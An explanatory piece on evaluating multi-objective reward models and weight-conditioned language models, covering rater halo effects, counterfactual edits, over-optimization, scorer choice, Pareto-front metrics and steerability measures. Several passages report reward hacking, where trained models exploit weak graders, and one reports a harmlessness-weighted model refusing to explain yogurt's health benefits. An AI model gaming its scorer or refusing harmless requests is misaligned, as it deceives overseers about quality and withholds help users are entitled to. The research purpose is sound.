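Human ratings are an imperfect standard because raters may not judge each objective separately. Haldar and colleagues note that crowd workers rated the four qualities of news summaries almost interchangeably, while experts separated them. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that when people rated a model highly on one attribute, they tended to rate it highly on the others too. This overall impression didn't fully explain the ratings, though, because they were still linked to people's stated priorities after the researchers removed its effect. Having trained raters judge one objective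 each should reduce the problem.

Sunkavalli measured halo in model graders as the correlations that remained among an essay's five sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality and the grader's harshness. The correlations averaged 0.26 across the twelve models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In a later comparison on two sets of English essays, the models' median was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. Two human graders had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No model exceeded the higher human value on either set. However, an earlier comparison that used different essays for models and people had suggested that models show more halo, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

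Grading each quality in a separate call can reduce halo. When six of the cheaper models did this, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used separate calls in its main tests for the same reason. Each reply then needs one call per objective instead of a single call.

Conciseness may be easier than other qualities to score separately from overall quality. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), Llama 3 ranked descriptions of computer code on five criteria. Rankings on four of them correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while conciseness correlated at only 0.40. Descriptions that are good on one of the four criteria may also be good on the others, so these correlations alone don't prove a halo effect.

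The design of multi-attribute reward models makes them vulnerable to halo effects. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), one network turns a reply into a list of numbers, and each attribute's score is a different weighted combination of those numbers. The paper's theory assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. This may help predict which reply people like, but it also means that correlated scores could reflect either real quality or an overall impression that affects every score. Reward models can also learn halo effects from the human choices they are trained on. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people ranked AI-generated images higher when the faces were more attractive, and that image reward models had the same bias.

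### Changing one thing at a time

Correlations can't show which feature of a reply changed its score, so the evaluator edits replies and scores them again. The score should change when an edit affects how well the reply meets the objective, and stay the same when the edit affects only unrelated features. Whether length, formatting or tone is unrelated depends on the objective. For example, adding filler to a bean recipe should lower its brevity score but not its harmlessness score.

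A scorer needs to be tested both on edits that should leave its score unchanged and on edits that should change it, since a scorer that gives every reply 0.5 passes the first test perfectly. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Edits to style alone left the verdict unchanged 94.5% of the time, but largely because the judges also missed changes they were supposed to detect. Edits that human annotators agreed had changed how far a claim overreached, such as deleting "may" from "may improve performance", changed the verdict only 31.9% of the time.

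Language models can write the edited versions, but they tend to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how this can mislead. They took film reviews, added typos to those that began with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model gave lower scores to reviews that open with a vowel. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives the correct effect of zero.

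This method works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, which is doubtful for some edits. Shortening a reply may remove a safety warning that lengthening it doesn't restore. *DynaCF* (2026) automatically rejects edits that share too few words with the original and, in subjects such as maths, edits that drop any of the original's numbers, but a person should still read a sample of the edits.

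Reber and colleagues found that simply comparing long replies with short ones greatly overstated how much leading reward models favored length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that existing reward models gave longer maths answers lower scores, but those answers may have been worse for reasons other than length.

Length can also inflate a scorer's agreement with human ratings. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a predictor using only surface features recovered 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Before trusting a learned scorer's agreement with human ratings, an evaluator should check how well word count alone predicts those ratings on the same replies.

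### Scoring a model that trained on the scorer

A scorer can pass all these checks on ordinary replies and still fail on replies from a model trained to maximize its score. Training favors whatever scores highly, including replies that the scorer overrates. After enough training, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

In a 2022 experiment described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized against one reward model and measured quality with another, which served as the true standard. The true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the score being optimized kept rising.

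Newer scorers have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers against checklists. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. Leaving out a random part of each checklist at every training step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that scorers that reason before grading also help only partly.

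Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the checklist items a model was newly credited with meeting at each stage of training on medical tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the share of these items that three stronger judges unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a better scorer, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, when the judges compared answers from before and after training, without using the checklist, completeness had improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but conciseness had dropped by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, so the checklist rarely rewarded leaving anything out, and a more accurate scorer wouldn't have changed that.

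In a weight-conditioned model, over-optimization is probably worst at extreme weights, where training optimizes almost entirely for one scorer. The longest and shortest replies the model can give may therefore look better than they are. An evaluator should rescore the model at every weight vector, using scorers that were not used to train it or to choose which version to keep. Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which exposed the collapse of Rewards-in-Context.

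Another scorer may share the first one's errors, even if it comes from a different company. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading model judges provide only about as much independent information as two. They also describe a checker whose success at rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them improved. The evaluator therefore needs new human ratings of the trained model's own replies, though not of every reply. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of 300 responses as its main standard and had model judges rate all 2,500, with no judge rating a model from its own provider.

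### Choosing between rules and learned scorers

A rule-based scorer always gives the same reply the same score, and anyone can see how it calculated that score. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed formulas for reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length to avoid mistaking a scorer's error for a failure of the language model.

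However, a rule measures only what its formula covers. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) avoided learned scorers for most objectives because their errors would add noise, but its main helpfulness score was a word count that reached its maximum at 150 words, so an irrelevant answer of that length would get full marks. The text proxies in the PRISM reanalysis had the same weakness. Even apparently simple rules can make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the correct one. For example, a checker that compares text may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2.

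A learned scorer can account for meaning, such as whether a warning fits the question, but the reasons for its scores are hard to inspect and its errors may be easier to exploit than a rule-based scorer's. For example, some model judges have approved a response that was just a colon. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based scorer rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

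Rules are better than learned scorers for qualities that can be defined by counting or matching, such as a word limit, a required format or an answer that can be checked against a complete key. Thoroughness, harmlessness and empathy need learned scorers. Brevity may suit either. A word count is enough if Ben wants few words, but not if he wants no padding, because a hundred words may be brief for a hard question and long-winded for an easy one. To choose between the two scorers, the evaluator can ask people like Ben to rate the brevity of replies to hard and easy questions. If a word count predicts their ratings as well as a learned scorer does, the word count is preferable because a model has fewer ways to exploit it.

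## Measuring the range of trade-offs a model can offer

Once the scorers work, the evaluator can measure the model's front, the best trade-offs it reaches across a range of weight vectors. Suppose the cooking assistant's average scores for thoroughness and brevity match those of the three good bean replies: (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9).

A hypothetical rival assistant gives everyone the same kind of reply, which scores 0.7 on both objectives. Anyone whose weight for thoroughness is between 0.29 and 0.71 would be better off with the rival, but Ana and Ben would be worse off. Some standard metrics rate the first assistant higher, and others the rival.

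### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the size of the region between a front and a fixed reference point, which is usually a bad result that every model beats. With two objectives, each result covers a rectangle whose opposite corner is the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once:

HV = volume of the union of the boxes from the reference point to each result

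From the reference point (0, 0), the assistant's area splits into three vertical strips:

0.2 × 0.9 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.6 + (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.48

Hypervolume is arguably the most commonly reported metric in multi-objective reinforcement learning, according to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026). Its main attraction is that a front that completely dominates another always gets a higher hypervolume, which many other metrics don't guarantee.

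When neither front dominates, the ranking can depend on the reference point. The rival's hypervolume from (0, 0) is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the assistant that can't personalize wins narrowly. Other reference points give different results:

| Reference point | Three replies | One reply for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| (0.13, 0.13) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| (0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.63 | 1.44 |

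The reference points in the first and last rows follow published rules. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score on each objective across all methods and subtract a tenth of the range, which gives 0.13 here. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests going a full range below the front's lowest scores if extreme results matter, which gives −0.5. A distant reference point adds a long strip beside each end of the front, so the full guide and the single line count for more. This favors the distant point, since personalization exists largely for users like Ana and Ben, but it is safest to report results for both points and treat two methods as tied if their order reverses.

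*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) notes that if the reference point is rescaled along with the scores, every hypervolume is multiplied by the same constant, so comparisons between models don't change. But if an evaluator rescales the lowest observed scores to 0 and keeps the reference point at (0, 0), the guide and the single-line reply add nothing to the hypervolume, because each has the lowest score on one objective. The three-reply assistant then gets 0.33, all from the paragraph reply, and the rival gets 0.51.

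Hypervolume also gives more weight to improvements in the middle of the front. Raising the paragraph's thoroughness by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the hypervolume, while the same improvement to the full guide adds 0.02. But Ana would choose the guide in either case, so improving the guide is worth 0.09 to her and improving the paragraph is worth nothing.

Hypervolume also depends on the number of weight vectors. If a front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), five evenly spaced results give a hypervolume of 0.375 and eleven give 0.45 for the same model. A very high hypervolume can mean that there is hardly any trade-off to personalize. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) steered a reward model with five mixtures of examples of when to answer and when to refuse. The model's hypervolume reached 0.99 out of a possible 1, which requires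 high accuracy on both tasks at once.

### Sparsity and spacing

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighboring results. The usual formula, given in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), sorts the N results on each objective, squares the gaps between neighbors, adds them up over all the objectives and divides by N − 1. Lower is better. The assistant's gaps are 0.3 and 0.4 on both objectives, so its sparsity is

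(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.25

Spacing measures how uneven the gaps are. It is the standard deviation of each result's distance to its nearest neighbor. Those distances are all 0.5 here, so the spacing is 0, the best possible value.

A useless front can score very well on both metrics. If the assistant gave only paragraphs scoring (0.62, 0.58), (0.60, 0.60) and (0.58, 0.62), the front's sparsity would fall to 0.0008 and its spacing would still be 0, but Ana and Ben would no longer get the replies they want. *LEMUR* (2026) therefore recommends reading sparsity together with hypervolume, which would drop from 0.48 to 0.38 in this case.

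A better front can have worse sparsity. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trained a single model that takes the preference weights through its internal parameters, and compared it with rewarded soups, which merges specialist models. With Llama 2 and eleven weight vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea had the larger hypervolume, 840 against 519, but worse sparsity, 5,333 against 890, and worse spacing, 276 against 90. This is probably because the same number of results had to cover a longer front.

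Sparsity values from different papers are rarely comparable. On an evenly covered front, testing 21 weight vectors instead of 11 cuts sparsity to a quarter of its value. An objective with a larger scale dominates the sum across objectives. The formula also varies, since Zhong and colleagues additionally divide by the number of objectives.

### Expected utility

Expected utility brings in the users. For each weight vector, the evaluator finds the result with the highest weighted sum, then averages these maxima:

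EU = average over weight vectors w of [the highest value of w1\*r1 + ... + wK\*rK among all results]

With weights of (0.9, 0.1), the full guide scores highest, at 0.83. With (0.5, 0.5), the paragraph scores highest, at 0.60, and with (0.1, 0.9), the single line does, at 0.83. The personalized assistant's expected utility is therefore (0.83 + 0.60 + 0.83) / 3 = 0.753, which is higher than the rival's, since the rival scores 0.70 for everyone.

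That result depends on who the users are. If eight in ten had equal weights, one in ten resembled Ana and one in ten resembled Ben, the assistant's expected utility would be 0.646, lower than the rival's. Papers usually spread the weight vectors evenly or draw them at random, but real users' weights may be concentrated in one region. An evaluator who has estimated users' weights should average over those instead.

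Expected utility needs no reference point, but it depends on the scale of the scores. If the brevity scorer ran from 0 to 10 and the weights stayed the same, the paragraph would be worth 1.14 to Ana and the full guide 1.01. The scores therefore need to be on the same scale the evaluator used to estimate the weights.

The most serious assumption is that each user gets the best available result. de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that a weight-conditioned model can't guarantee this, so the metric may overstate the utility users receive. Some papers also use "expected utility" for a different quantity. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it using the result the model actually produces at each weight vector. This is average achieved utility, which Lee and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues call the inner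 product.

### Which weight vectors to test

With two objectives, a fine grid needs few weight vectors. Lee and colleagues used eleven, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and *C-MORL* (2024), which deals with reinforcement learning in general, used steps of 0.01. Grids become much coarser as objectives are added. Lee and colleagues used 13 weight vectors for three objectives. *C-MORL* used steps of 0.5 for six and nine objectives, so no test user gave weight to more than two objectives. Zhong and colleagues used 715 weight vectors for ten objectives, in steps of 0.25, so at most four objectives could have nonzero weight in any vector.

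Hypervolume is also harder to interpret with many objectives, because gains on each objective multiply together. On the ten-objective problem, Panacea had a hypervolume of 0.12 and rewarded soups had 0.01, which Zhong and colleagues describe as an order-of-magnitude advantage. Extending a front 28% farther from the reference point on every objective would be enough to increase its hypervolume about twelvefold.

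A coarse grid is risky because nobody knows beforehand on which weight vectors a model will perform badly. Lee and colleagues trained models on different distributions of weight vectors. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humor and helpfulness. Training mostly on extreme weights recovered that front. MAESTRO is meant to solve this problem by shifting the weights used during training.

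Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with Panacea, rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and Bone Soups, which merges models trained on mixtures of objectives. They trained each method five times. The table gives the averages for two pairs of objectives.

| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Average achieved utility | Lowest achieved utility | Summary–faithful: hypervolume | Average achieved utility | Lowest achieved utility |
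|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 |

MAESTRO is clearly ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness. It also leads on humor and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98 for Bone Soups. On summaries, its hypervolume lead over Bone Soups is far smaller than the variation between training runs. Panacea has the highest average utility on summaries but the lowest hypervolume, so its rank depends on the metric.

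The summary task may involve little trade-off between its objectives. When Lee and colleagues scored ordinary responses, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers ranked only 26% of pairs in the same order. For summary quality and faithfulness, the figure was 44%, close to the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. With a different summary scorer, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly. An evaluator should check how often the scorers agree before attributing a short front to the model.

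Panacea's results also show how much a baseline's performance depends on who trains it. It easily beat rewarded soups in Zhong and colleagues' experiments but lost to rewarded soups on harmlessness and helpfulness here, where Lee and colleagues had to write their own implementation of Panacea. The scorers also differed, so neither comparison is enough to tell which method is better.

### Worst-case loss

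Average utility can rise even when some users become much worse off. If a new version raises utility by 0.05 for 90% of weight vectors and lowers it by 0.30 for the other 10%, the average still rises by 0.015. Lee and colleagues prove this in general, so they report the lowest achieved utility and the gap between the best-served and worst-served weight vectors. The gap can be misleading because it can be small even for a model that ignores its weights.

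The lowest utility can mislead too, since some weight vectors are harder to satisfy than others. Over the three weight vectors in the example, the personalized assistant's lowest utility is 0.60 and the rival's is 0.70. A fairer measure is how much utility each user loses compared with the best result either assistant offers. The largest loss is 0.10 with the personalized assistant, at equal weights, and 0.13 with the rival, for both Ana and Ben.

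Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use this kind of loss to find out how few models a provider needs. For each weight vector, they compare the best model in a small collection with one optimized for exactly those weights:

worst-case loss = largest value, over weight vectors, of (best achievable weighted sum − best weighted sum in the collection)

They also report it as a percentage of the best achievable sum. If the cooking assistant dropped its paragraph and kept only the guide and the single line, the largest loss would be at equal weights, where the best reply's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, a loss of 0.05, or 8.3%.

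Their algorithm, PALM, avoids training a model for every weight vector. The best achievable sum at a point between two weight vectors can't exceed the corresponding average of the best sums at those two. Ana and Ben can each get 0.83, so a user with equal weights can get no more than 0.83. The guide and the single line give that user only 0.55, so the loss could be large, and PALM trains a model for those weights. It continues until the possible loss at every weight vector is within a chosen tolerance, then removes the models it doesn't need.

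Kim and colleagues compared these collections with others of the same size built from evenly spaced weights. In the two middle tasks, each "model" is a setting of multi-objective decoding, which combines specialists' predictions.

| Task | Objectives | Models kept | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst loss with evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 3 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
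| Safety | 2 | 4 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| General assistant | 3 | 5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 13.7% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 5 | 1.1% | 6.8% | 14.6% |

The general assistant's evenly spaced collection lost only 0.8% on average, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the 13.7%. The researchers picked its five weight vectors at random from a grid of six, so it probably lacked a model for users who care about only one objective. Evenly spaced weights can also produce redundant models. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the safety system gave nearly the same answer with equal weights as with all the weight on the second objective, but a different answer with weights of 0.70 and 0.30.

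These small losses suggest that a provider could offer a short menu of models instead of a continuous slider. However, the worst loss covers only the 20 to 200 weight vectors tested for each task, and the "best achievable" sum is only the best that the same training or decoding method achieved. PALM also trained more models than it kept (11 or 12 to get the five for HelpSteer). Like expected utility, the calculation assumes that someone matches each user with the right model.

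### From available responses to delivered ones

A good front shows that the model can produce responses with suitable scores, but how well those scores reflect the responses' suitability depends on the scorers. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, models weighted mostly toward harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The scorer used in training rewarded such refusals, while a separate harmlessness scorer penalized them.

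A good front also does not show that each user receives the right response. Suppose a bug reverses the weights, so that Ana gets the single line and Ben gets the full guide. The assistant's hypervolume is still 0.48, its sparsity 0.25 and its expected utility 0.753, because the same three results are available. But Ana and Ben now each have an achieved utility of 0.27, and the average is only 0.38. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that even a model that ignores the weights can do well on the standard metrics, and they propose checking whether each objective's score rises with its weight.

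## Testing whether responses follow the weights

An evaluator can catch a fault like the reversed weights by comparing each weight vector with the result it produces. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of weight vectors.
2. Generate replies to the same prompts at every weight vector.
3. Score every reply on every objective.
4. Average the scores at each weight vector and compare them with the weights.

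The prompts have to be the same at each weight vector because some questions call for longer answers than others. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot controller that takes weights for following commands, staying stable and saving energy. In simulation, they likewise repeated the same commands and disturbances at each weight vector, so that differences in behavior came from the weights.

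A second measure of each objective is also useful. When Mousa and colleagues ran a real robot over a recorded route, putting more weight on following commands cut its average position error from 0.53 to 0.41 metres but raised its velocity error from 0.44 to 0.49 metres per second. Whether the robot followed the weights better depends on which error the evaluator uses.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores generated replies at different mixtures of helpfulness and verbosity. It also takes pairs of existing replies and counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred one, which takes less compute because the model generates nothing. A model could do well on this second check and still write replies quite different from the preferred ones, so the check can't replace scoring the model's own replies.

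### Comparing the weights with the results

Achieved utility is the weighted sum of the model's average scores at the weight vector it was given.

Spearman's rank correlation checks whether an objective's score rises with its weight. The evaluator ranks the weight vectors by the weight they give to thoroughness, ranks them again by the thoroughness of the replies, and takes the difference d between the two ranks for each. With n weight vectors and no ties,

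rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Each objective has its own correlation between its weight and its score. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher score, and −1 means it always brings a lower one.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the weight vector, w, and the vector of average scores, r:

cosine similarity = (w1\*r1 + ... + wK\*rK) / (length of w × length of r)

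The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the scores are in the same proportions as the weights.

The table shows these measures for four versions of the cooking assistant, using the weight vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). The first two versions have the same three replies, but the second has the bug that reverses the weights. The third adjusts its replies only slightly, producing the three similar paragraphs that scored so well on sparsity. The fourth is the rival that scores 0.7 on both objectives for everyone. Utilities and cosines are averages over the three weight vectors.

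| Assistant | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Achieved utility | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0.48 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Reversed weights | 0.48 | 0.753 | 0.380 | −1 | 0.549 |
| Tiny adjustments | 0.38 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 1 | 0.868 |
| Same reply for everyone | 0.49 | 0.700 | 0.700 | Undefined | 0.854 |

The bug changes the correlation from 1 to −1. Expected utility minus achieved utility is 0.373, the average utility users lose because the assistant gives them the wrong one of its own replies.

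Neither achieved utility nor rank correlation is enough on its own. The rival ignores the weights but achieves higher utility than the assistant with tiny adjustments. That assistant has a perfect correlation, although Ana and Ben would hardly notice the difference between the replies they get. An evaluator should report both measures, along with the range of scores on each objective.

Cosine similarity is the least useful of the three. The rival gets 0.854 without using the weights. A terrible reply scoring (0.09, 0.02) would have the same cosine as the full guide, because cosine depends only on the proportions between scores. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also point out that the cosine doesn't show the direction of an error. For a user with equal weights, scores of (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) both give 0.949, so the evaluator can't tell which objective the model neglected.

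### An experiment with game-playing agents

de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether standard metrics can distinguish an agent that uses its weights from agents that can't. They used three video games, each with three objectives: Tetris, a multiplayer version of Snake, and a simplified battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base.

In each game, the researchers compared three kinds of agent: one that received the weight vector as an input, one that trained under the same changing weights but never saw them, and an ordinary agent that learned from a single fixed reward. They trained 30 agents of each kind per game and kept the best, judged by game performance and by total reward with equal weights. They then tested the agents at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

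| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | Uses weights | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Battle game | Never sees weights | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| Battle game | Ordinary | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| Snake | Uses weights | 1.02 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| Snake | Never sees weights | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Snake | Ordinary | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| Tetris | Uses weights | 0.43 | 5.82 | 0.72 |
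| Tetris | Never sees weights | 0.12 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | Ordinary | 0.13 | 5.68 | 0.65 |

The ordinary agent had the highest hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games. The agent that uses weights scored slightly better on cosine similarity in two games and tied in Snake. Sparsity distinguished that agent from the others in every game, but its value was at least twelve times theirs, and lower sparsity is normally better.

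The ordinary agent's high scores have some merit, since it was better at two of the games. A skilled agent that ignores the weights can serve users better than a less skilled one that follows them. But an evaluator can't tell from hypervolume and expected utility which kind of agent they have.

The rank correlations show how well the agent that uses weights follows each weight. In Tetris, they were 0.87 for clearing several lines at once, 0.73 for dropping pieces quickly and 0.70 for rotating them. In the battle game, they were 0.74 for gaining experience and 0.52 for staying alive, but only 0.06 for destroying towers. Snake had the widest range, with 0.96 for avoiding collisions, −0.16 for eating food and −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes. Raising the weight on eating remains therefore tended to make the snake eat fewer of them. The researchers suspect a problem with the reward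 design, in which eating remains earns 0.01, eating food earns 0.1 and a collision carries a penalty of 1. The average correlation in Snake is 0.05, so reporting only the average would hide both the best and worst results.

The researchers left out the correlation for the two kinds of agent that have no weight input. It is undefined if the scores don't vary, and it is noise if they vary only by chance.

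These are small agents that train in minutes, and their scores come directly from the game, so the size of the correlations doesn't show how well language models follow weights. But the weaknesses of hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity would appear with any model that takes weights, because they come from the formulas. Language models add difficulties that the games lack, such as faulty scorers and prompts that call for very different replies.

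The researchers also changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, from rewarding only combos and fast drops to rewarding only rotation. After a short lag, the agent began rotating pieces much more often. A similar test would be useful for chatbots, because a user may change the settings partway through a conversation that already contains replies in the old style.

### How each weight affects the other objectives

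A rank correlation covers one objective at a time. To see what else changes, an evaluator can build a response matrix, which shows how each weight affects every score. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, used one to study simulated humanoid robots with five style objectives, such as saving energy and lifting the feet. They raised one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 evenly spaced settings, divided the remaining weight equally among the other objectives, and then did the same for the next weight. Each entry in the matrix is

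response of objective j to weight k = (change in j's score) / (change in k's weight)

Suppose the cooking assistant had a third objective, warmth, and produced this invented matrix:

| | Raising the thoroughness weight | Raising the brevity weight | Raising the warmth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness score | **0.80** | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| Brevity score | −0.75 | **0.85** | −0.45 |
| Warmth score | 0.05 | −0.10 | **0.30** |

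The bold entries show how strongly each objective responds to its own weight, and they average 0.65. The other entries average 0.35, ignoring their signs. Huang and colleagues divide the first average by the second to get selectivity, which is 1.86 here. Raising the warmth weight lowers brevity by more than it increases warmth, even though the overall selectivity looks good. The extra weight came equally from thoroughness and brevity, yet thoroughness hardly changed, so the assistant is probably adding friendly padding.

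An effect on another objective isn't always a fault, because the two may conflict. When the only objectives are thoroughness and brevity, the original assistant has entries of 0.875 and −0.875, so its selectivity is 1, even though every user gets the best reply available. Selectivity is more informative with three or more objectives, especially when some of them don't naturally conflict.

Selectivity can also improve because the weights have less effect overall. Huang and colleagues compared ways of training the robots. When they combined all the objectives into one reward at the start, the average response was 0.454 to an objective's own weight and 0.285 to other weights, for a selectivity of 1.61. Keeping the objectives separate until a later stage of training raised selectivity to 2.16, but roughly halved the response to an objective's own weight, to 0.232. In a second simulator, both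 methods produced about the same response to an objective's own weight, and combining the objectives later still produced smaller responses to other weights.

### When the order is right but the size is wrong

Huang and colleagues also report rank accuracy, the share of pairs of settings in which the higher weight brings the higher score. Chance would give about 0.5. For robots trained with a single combined reward, rank accuracy was 0.89 for smoothness of movement and 0.88 for foot clearance, so both weights had reliable effects. But smoothness responded only about a fifth as strongly to its own weight as foot clearance did (0.165 versus 0.790).

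When the settings are evenly spaced, the average response depends only on the first and last scores, because the scores at the 13 settings in between cancel out of the formula. A score that rises steadily, one that jumps at a single setting and one that dips in the middle can all have the same average response, so an evaluator should plot the scores. In Huang and colleagues' plots, the different training methods gave similar energy scores once the energy weight reached about 0.4, which the average response wouldn't show.

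The best response can stay the same over a range of weights and then change abruptly. In the bean example, the single line has the highest weighted sum when the thoroughness weight is below 0.43, the paragraph between 0.43 and 0.57, and the full guide above 0.57. A perfect assistant with only these replies would change its answer twice as the weight rose from 0 to 1. On a grid of eleven weights, the ties would reduce its rank correlation to 0.90. An assistant that changed its answer a little at every step could have a rank correlation of 1 and still give Ana a worse reply.

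He et al. illustrate the issue with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. They trained agents on weighted sums of the two objectives, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for wood, and one activity dominated the results. They count this as a failure to follow the weights. That is correct if a weight of 0.7 is a target for the balance between the activities, but if the weight expresses importance, spending nearly all the time on one activity may be the best choice.

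To check whether the response to importance weights is the right size, the evaluator can compare the utility achieved at each weight vector with the best achievable weighted sum, as in the worst-case loss calculation. A large difference means the response is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. If there is no difference, the shape of the curve doesn't matter.

### Miscalibration and side effects

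When users ask for a specific change, an evaluator can measure the size and direction of the error separately. Chang and colleagues did this by asking language models to rewrite texts to meet requests such as "make this much more formal". They used formulas to score every text from 0 to 1 on four attributes, including formality and length. They gave each of 64 source texts 32 goals, 2,048 in all. Each goal changed three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. Random selection ensured that unusual requests, such as more formal but shorter, appeared as often as common ones.

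Steering error is the distance between the target and the text the model produced. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / (distance requested)

side effect = (error at right angles to the requested direction) / (distance actually moved)

Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for both reading difficulty and formality. The user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.7, which on Chang and colleagues' scale means going from about a seventh-grade to a tenth-grade level in US schools, and to leave its formality alone. The model produces a text at (0.6, 0.6). It has gone only two-thirds of the way on difficulty and has also made the text more formal:

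steering error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.224

miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33

side effect = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71

The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. In this example, the angle was 45 degrees. Evaluations should report the score alongside miscalibration, because a model that makes a text simpler when the user wants it harder, and changes nothing else, has a side-effect score of 0 but a miscalibration above 1.

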